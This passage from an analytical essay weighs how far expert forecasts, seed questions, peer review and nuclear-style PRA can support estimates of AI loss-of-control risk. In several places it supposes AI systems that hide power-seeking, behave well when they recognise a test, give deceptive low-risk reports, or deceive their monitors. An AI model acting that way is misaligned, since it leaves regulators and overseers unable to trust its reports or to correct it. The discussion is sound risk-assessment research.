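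In effect, everyone received the same event tree and only had to fill in the probabilities, which makes it much easier to see where they disagree. A funder who wanted to narrow the disagreement would learn more from research on whether safe systems are hard to build than from another argument about incentives. But sharing a structure does not make any of the overall estimates more credible, and here it did not make them converge.

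Some reviewers also rejected the structure. Nate Soares and Eli Lifland argued that it is more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. The choice matters because people hesitate to give extreme probabilities. Suppose an expert never goes above 80% for any step. If six things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, the expert's estimate of the risk can't exceed

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

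Suppose an expert is too cautious to give any step in an argument more than an 80% chance, even assuming the earlier steps hold. The expert's estimate of the risk then can't exceed 26% if six things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but it can't be below 74% if six things must go right for humanity to avoid one.

The forecasts show signs of this problem. The superforecasters' medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole chain was 1%. This gap may be partly due to arithmetic, since multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the products. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Carlsmith again got about 5% using three steps, but he had chosen the numbers to be consistent, so the match is not an independent check.

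Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate is unstable. The total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for each step, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also says that the steps are too loosely defined for a forecasting contest. Scoring experts would therefore require other questions.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions about threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 of those questions are now known. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

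| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, but they overestimated it in some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Both groups also expected companies to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

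The specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters, which may justify giving them more weight on AI. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.002 for the specialists and 0.00003 for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, this would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four results could have the same explanation, that AI improved faster than either group expected. If the four questions carry only as much information as one, the odds fall to about 3 to 1.

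The institute has since started a monthly survey of AI experts and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. If that refers to variance, one expert's range is typically about 70% as wide as the panel's (1/√2 ≈ 0.71), so a decision-maker who consults a single expert will see too little uncertainty.

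The table below shows how some newer forecasts have done. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
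| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer, in 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Longest software tasks, by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
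| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | 60% chance by 2040 (experts) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Forecasts one year ahead were sometimes very accurate, as the FrontierMath result shows, though the same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Longer-range forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of progress. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054.

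Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so forecasters split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also thinks he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If ability grows steadily, a score may go from 2% to 4% and later from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, so someone who expects equal steps will forecast too low. Todd graded his own forecasts, but he doesn't seem to have been lenient, since he found that two of the five were far too low.

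Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Two of its contributors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

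Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted faster AI progress than occurred, but they were closer than most forecasters. This record is a weak set of seed scores for their estimates of the risk, which they had put at 30% and 65% as reviewers of Carlsmith's argument. The pace of AI mainly affects the first step in that argument, and the superforecasters had already given that step 80%. Raising it to 100% would lift their total only from 1% to 1.25%. Forecasters have no comparable record on the steps that caused most of the disagreement.

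Faster progress could still raise the later probabilities because, as Carlsmith points out, it would leave people less time to learn from early failures and correct them. However, the small economic effects so far give some support to the view that ability turns into power slowly, although two years of employment figures are weak evidence either way.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used the tournament to test directly whether accuracy on short-term questions correlates with views of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Yet the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, while the median specialist put it at 12%.

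This suggests that weighting these participants by their scores would have changed the panel's estimate of long-term risk very little. It doesn't prove that skill fails to transfer, because nobody knows which long-term view is right. The participants' accuracy also varied little, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Questions closer to loss of control might show larger differences in the experts' accuracy.

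### What a seed set could contain

The answer to a seed question for loss of control should depend on the same things as the answer to the real question. Four kinds of question come close enough to meeting this condition to consider.

| Kind of question | Example | Wait for the answer | Nearest step in Carlsmith's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a named test | Best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index in a year | A year | Powerful systems become possible |
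| Unreleased evaluation | Share of hacking tasks that a new AI model completed in a company's private tests | None | Powerful systems become possible |
| Rate of a specified misbehaviour | Share of 1,000 runs in which a new model tries to switch off its monitoring | Days to weeks | Safe systems are much harder to build |
| Human response | Hours until security staff stop a rogue agent planted as a drill | Days to weeks | Humanity permanently loses power |

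Forecasts of scores on named tests are the easiest to organise. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

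Suppose an expert had been asked in October 2025 for the best score thirteen months later, and had given quantiles of 3%, 8% and 25%. The middle figure is three times the October score and the top one is ten times, but the score doubled about four times and ended far above 25%. The question would have shown that the expert was too confident that progress would be slow.

The organisers would need to fix the details in advance, such as who runs the test, how much computing power the agent may use, and whether unreleased models count. Otherwise experts could lose points for misreading the question. Even then, skill at freelance work helps to show whether powerful AI systems exist, but not whether they would seek power or whether people could stop them. Two experts could therefore predict every score perfectly and still give probabilities of loss of control that differ by a factor of a thousand.

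Unreleased evaluations have the advantage that the answers already exist. A company could ask outside experts ten questions about a new model before publishing the results, and score their predictions the same day. However, the company's own staff could not take part, although they may be among the best-informed experts. The company would also choose which results to use, and might pick easy or flattering ones. To prevent this, an outside organiser could select the questions before the tests begin.

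Rates of misbehaviour are closer to the target because they depend on whether training produces systems that behave as intended. But the obvious question, how often a system misbehaves in an ordinary test, may not separate the competing views. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against visible power-seeking would remove much of it. Someone more pessimistic might expect the same training to teach a system to hide its power-seeking. Both would predict a low rate in the test.

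A better question is how much the rate changes when the system has good reason to believe nobody is watching. The optimist would predict a small difference and the pessimist a large one, so the result would be evidence for one view over the other. Researchers would have to convince the system that it was unobserved, which will become harder as AI systems get better at recognising tests.

Questions about human response have received less attention, but they bear on the step where Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most. Carlsmith's hope that people will regain control rests partly on how they react to early failures, for example by recalling products, passing laws or making international agreements. Organisers could ask whether a company will withdraw a product within a month of its next serious incident, or whether a government will restrict it within a year. These events are observable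 and involve real institutions, but they are much smaller than a loss of control. A company that can stop one misbehaving agent in a drill might fail against thousands that coordinate.

Ten questions about one AI model would provide less information than they seem to, because an expert who misjudges how its developer trained it could get all ten wrong. The questions should therefore vary in kind and cover models from several companies. They would also need to be replaced regularly, since someone who understood the systems of 2024 may not understand those of 2026.

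Conditional questions could connect these small results to larger consequences. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how society would change under several hypothetical conditions. Organisers can score such a forecast only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 30% chance, 20 questions will yield about six scores.

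Even good near-term questions may do little to resolve disagreement about AI risk. Sceptics and people worried about AI risk have worked together to find questions that could bring their views closer. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and the answer to one such question would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point.

A seed set could thus identify experts who are badly overconfident about AI systems, and perhaps those who understand misbehaviour better than others. The most relevant questions available are about misbehaviour rates and human responses, but even these do not test whether an expert can judge how a struggle between people and many capable AI systems would end.

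### AI systems in place of experts

Few people know a lot about both AI and the harm in question, so Murray and colleagues explored using language models to supply estimates for their risk models, after comparing their estimates with those of human experts. Language models can answer thousands of seed questions, which would overcome the main limit of a ten-question test, and organisers can ask them the same question many times to see how stable their answers are.

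AI systems have also become good forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its forecasting benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points.

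Selecting forecasters mattered a great deal in that contest. A team of all 274 AI forecasters lost to the professionals by about 12 points. So a large panel of AI systems is not automatically good, and scoring its members on questions with known answers is as useful as scoring human experts that way.

This success is on ordinary questions, and estimates of loss of control differ from those in two ways. Every step after the first in Carlsmith's chain is conditional, and Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the AI systems of a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. Specialists he spoke to thought that current systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing current systems with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see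 what each condition leads to, which they cannot do in the real world.

The other difference is that the subject here is AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September. Close agreement between an AI panel and a human one is therefore weak evidence that either is right about AI. A language model may agree with human experts because it was trained on their forecasts, or on text by people who think as they do, and it will then repeat their errors. Human answers are also a poor substitute for ground truth when the humans' totals differ by a factor of millions.

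Organisers can reduce this dependence by testing an older AI model on events that happened after its training ended, so the answers cannot be in its training data. They can also compare models from different companies, although these may share errors too.

It is harder to deal with the circularity that Jackson and colleagues warned about. The error in an AI system's estimate could depend on the very danger that it is estimating. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is hiding dangerous goals. An honest system would report a low risk 90% of the time, and a deceptive one would always do so. After the system reports a low risk, the chance that it is deceptive is

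(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

The system's reassuring answer has made the regulator slightly more worried. Good scores on seed questions would not help, because a deceptive system could answer those honestly and mislead only on the question that matters. A report of high risk would be more informative, since a deceptive system would have little reason to give one.

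## How much confidence the checks can add to a loss-of-control estimate

Suppose a developer's risk model gives a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing control of an AI system, and the model has passed peer review. A regulator's estimate of the risk should depend less on that figure than on how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it were.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

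Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A). In their example, a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is

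10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

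Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examine an older American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some feared that the American machine could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

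The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody could have observed an Earth that had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected bound, one in a trillion, was lower than the original. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, and P(X | not A) has to allow for this.

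Uncertainty about an argument could lower a middling risk estimate as easily as raise it, but it is more likely to raise a very small one. If the model's estimate is one in a million, almost any other value is higher. If the estimate is 5%, a modest chance of a flaw changes it very little.

Ord and colleagues say their argument does not forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but they see no plausible way for it to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. For AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry about tiny probabilities hardly applies, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". Ord and colleagues' argument therefore matters mostly when somebody claims that the risk of losing control is very low.

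Such claims can be extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

### What a favourable review adds

An illustrative case shows how much a review can help. The developer's model gives a risk of one in a million per year. Before any review, a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a fatal flaw, meaning one that makes the figure worthless. Reviewers pass 90% of sound models and 50% of fatally flawed ones. After a pass, the chance of a fatal flaw is

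(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%

The table assumes that if the model is fatally flawed, the risk is 1 in 100 per year.

| Reviews passed | Chance of a fatal flaw | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 in 500 |
| One | 12% | 1 in 820 |
| Two, fully independent | 7% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Two, the second with the same blind spots as the first | 12% | 1 in 820 |

With one or two passes, the total risk stays near 1 in 1,000. The developer's figure contributes less than 0.2% of that, so the table would be the same if the figure were one in a billion. It would take 14 fully independent passes to bring the risk from a flawed model down to one in a million.

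Real reviewers probably fall between the last two rows because they share some blind spots. Suppose a quarter of fatal flaws are of a kind that no reviewer would notice, so that models with these flaws pass as often as sound ones. Then the chance of a fatal flaw stays above about 6%, and the total risk above about 1 in 1,700, however many reviews the model passes.

Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of calculation, model and theory, which helps show where blind spots are likely. A careful reviewer can catch a calculation error. A second team might catch a model error, such as the one made in 1954 when the designers of an American hydrogen bomb left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin made a theory error when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and no contemporary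 could have corrected him because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Theories of how AI systems acquire goals are much younger than the physics Kelvin used.

Every input to the table is a guess. The 20% doesn't come from a survey, and the PRAs described earlier don't amount to one. The Indian Point PRA had serious omissions, but the NRC's revised totals were within a factor of four of the originals. The Fukushima Daiichi PRA left out a hazard that could have raised its total by a factor of at least 26. The pass rates are also guesses, because the only test described here that used planted errors involved one reviewer and three errors.

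The risk if the model is flawed matters most, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what it is. A reasonable approach is to use the estimate one would have made without the model. For AI, such estimates vary widely. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' median of 1% by 2070 is roughly 1 in 5,000 per year, and Kokotajlo's 65% is roughly 1 in 50. After one favourable review, the total annual risk would be about 1 in 40,000 with the first figure and 1 in 400 with the second. Both may be too low, because the forecasts were of existential catastrophe, which is narrower than loss of control.

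The choice of fallback therefore changes the total by a factor of 100, while the review changes it by less than a factor of two. Even with the superforecasters' figure, the total is 25 times what the developer reported.

A developer can add more confidence by offering several arguments, each sufficient on its own. The black-hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider includes three such arguments: any black holes would evaporate; stable ones would keep an electric charge; and any neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail 1 time in 1,000.

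An AI developer could similarly argue that its system does not seek power, that monitoring would catch it if it did, and that it could not survive outside the company's computers. But a system that can deceive its testers might also deceive its monitors, so underestimating its ability to deceive would undermine the first two arguments.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Confidence in nuclear reviews depends on conditions that AI systems only partly meet. Each unmet condition makes a flawed risk model more likely to pass review.

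A nuclear PRA describes one plant with a fixed design, as built and operated. AI developers can freeze a version of a system, along with its tools and permissions, for reviewers to assess, but they can't freeze the situations it will meet. Jackson and colleagues note that PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings.

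**Failure data for components.** AI developers can run a system a thousand times in a day, whereas a nuclear plant needs decades to collect that many generator starts. But the AI runs may not resemble real use. A generator does much the same thing in a test as in an accident. This is also largely true of some AI safeguards, such as an alarm or a procedure for cutting off a system's network access, so developers could collect useful failure rates for those.

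For a test to add confidence, the system must not react to being tested. Pumps meet this condition, but a dangerous AI system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Passing would then provide no evidence of safety, just as a second review adds none if it has the same blind spots as the first.

**Reviewers with full access.** AI companies could give reviewers access to their documents and staff, as plant owners do, but the AI system itself would still be hard to inspect. Jackson and colleagues describe the decision logic of language models as opaque. Sandia's analysts could find the missing pipe break at Indian Point because the plant's pipes and their connections were on record, whereas no equivalent record shows what an AI system will do.

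A nuclear peer review takes about ten weeks, and the plant then runs for years. If an AI developer replaced its system every twelve weeks, a review of the same length that began on release day would finish only two weeks before the system was replaced. Regulators could solve much of this problem by requiring a completed review before each release, though the delay would burden developers and users.

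These differences suggest that reviewers would pass more than 50% of flawed models of AI risk. If they passed 80%, a favourable review would lower the chance of a fatal flaw only from 20% to 18%. Even meeting all five conditions would not be enough, since the plant at Fukushima was finished, stable and open to inspection.

### What an estimate can support

Many decisions don't depend on the total risk, and the checks give more support to some uses of an estimate than to others.

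| Use | What has to be right | Support from the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak points | The weak point itself, which engineers can inspect | Good |
| Ranking safeguards | Their relative effects, including on routes outside the model | Fair |
| Tracking change | The model's error must stay the same over time | Fair for a reactor, weak for AI |
| Showing that the risk is below a threshold | The total, including whatever the model leaves out | Very weak |

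PRAs have a good record of finding weak points. According to Siu and colleagues, the 1975 study showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break designers had planned for. Later PRAs drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand it for a set time. Engineers could confirm these problems without trusting the total risk estimate. Similarly, a risk model could reveal that an AI system's monitoring and off switch depend on the same server, which would be worth knowing even if every probability in the model were wrong. But a risk model that reveals no weak points is only weak evidence that there are none.

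Rankings can survive large errors because many of the numbers cancel out. If a route to loss of control has three steps, halving the probability of any one of them halves the risk from that route, whatever the other two probabilities are. Suppose that one safeguard halves the risk from the modelled routes, m, but does nothing about the unmodelled routes, u. Another safeguard, such as running fewer copies of the system, cuts the risk from every route by 30%. The first is better only if

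0.5m > 0.3(m + u)

or u < ⅔m. The ranking therefore depends on a rough judgement about what the model leaves out, but not on the exact total.

Tracking change works in a similar way. Siu and colleagues say that the difference between two core damage frequencies is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than either figure is, because both come from nearly the same model. This advantage is lost if the model changes along with the system. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) gives the example of Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was originally about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice as high after recalculation. Someone following the published figures could have mistaken the improved calculation for an improvement in the plant's safety.

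Analysts can avoid this by applying the new model to the old system as well, as NASA did for the Space Shuttle. For AI, the error may also grow as systems improve. If each new system is better at recognising tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour could fall while the real rate rises.

A loss-of-control estimate is hardest to support when it is used to show that the risk is below a threshold, because it then has to cover the total risk. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 per year, the model would have to pass six fully independent reviews before the total fell below it, under the assumptions in the table of reviews. Showing that the risk is above a threshold is easier because analysts don't need the total. If they find one route with a well-supported risk of 1 in 1,000, anything they have left out can only add to that.

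### Misleading numbers and unstated ones

Critics of PRA argue that numbers nobody can validate do harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that the NRC has let plant owners cut back on tests and inspections based on incomplete and inaccurate assessments. It also says that a backup shutdown system at reactors designed by General Electric has proved much less reliable than predicted. The objection is stronger for AI, because estimates rest on even less evidence and a company may want to use a low one to justify a release.

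The usual defence of rough estimates is that decisions will rest on probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) acknowledges that the agency's older rules, which required plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents, contained "implied, but unquantified" judgements of probability. One such judgement was the emphasis on large pipe breaks, which became easier to question once analysts had calculated the risk from small breaks. A company that releases an AI system without an estimate is also treating the risk as acceptable, but outsiders have no number to dispute.

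This is a good reason to publish estimates, but not to rely on them. A probability of one in a million has the same basis and accuracy whether or not anyone states it. In most of the critics' examples, people use a figure to remove protection, which requires much more confidence than using it to add protection.

Estimates should sometimes be allowed to justify removing safeguards as well as adding them. Siu and colleagues describe requirements for controlling explosive gas after an accident, which the NRC relaxed for some types of plant when PRAs showed that the controls would not work in the accidents that mattered most, so the money and attention could go to something more useful. The PRAs had identified a specific reason that engineers could check, which is better grounds for removing a safeguard than a low total risk estimate.

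### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

The NRC's own compromise is to make "risk-informed" decisions, which treat the numerical results of a risk assessment as one consideration among several. Its white paper defines a "risk-based" decision as one that rests solely on those results. The agency does not endorse that approach because of uncertainties in PRA, such as whether the assessment is complete.

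The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018) shows how this works when an owner wants to change a plant's licence. The change must meet five principles:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It preserves defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
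- The owner monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the requirement for a small increase depends directly on the PRA's figures. The NRC will normally consider an increase in core damage frequency of less than 10⁻⁶ a year. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner must also show that the total frequency is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider larger increases.

Suppose the owner of the lost-grid plant wants to test its generators less often, which would raise the chance that both fail from 1% to 1.5%. The core damage frequency would rise by

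0.05 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. These figures are within the limits, but the owner would still have to show that the plant kept enough layers of protection if the generators failed, and would have to track how they performed. The NRC calls the boundaries between its bands "intentionally blurry", and says that PRA models are too approximate for the numbers alone to decide which band a change belongs in. It also expects more of a PRA when a decision relies on it more heavily.

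American rules now give PRA a larger role. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional route for licensing new reactors. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, Part 53 makes PRA central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security, while the older rules treat it as largely complementary. The final version is less strict about the method than the proposal was, and the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, welcomes the option of using other systematic evaluations of risk in its commentary, *Part 53*. The rule itself (eCFR, *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*) still requires owners to use these analyses "together with other generally accepted approaches", so the decisions remain risk-informed.

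AI regulators could adopt the same principle, but they have less to combine an estimate with. The NRC said it chose risk-informed regulation mainly because it already had a sound body of regulations. AI has no comparable set of engineering rules, so regulators could end up relying on the estimate alone. A legal limit on the estimated probability of loss of control would be risk-based if staying under it were enough to permit a release.

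A risk-informed decision would also require separate evidence. If a company wanted to let its AI agents act without human approval, and estimated that this would add very little risk, a regulator could ask what would stop an agent if the estimate were a thousand times too low. The company would then have to demonstrate a safeguard that did not depend on the agent's good behaviour, such as a limit on which systems the agent could reach, and show that its staff would notice if the safeguard failed.
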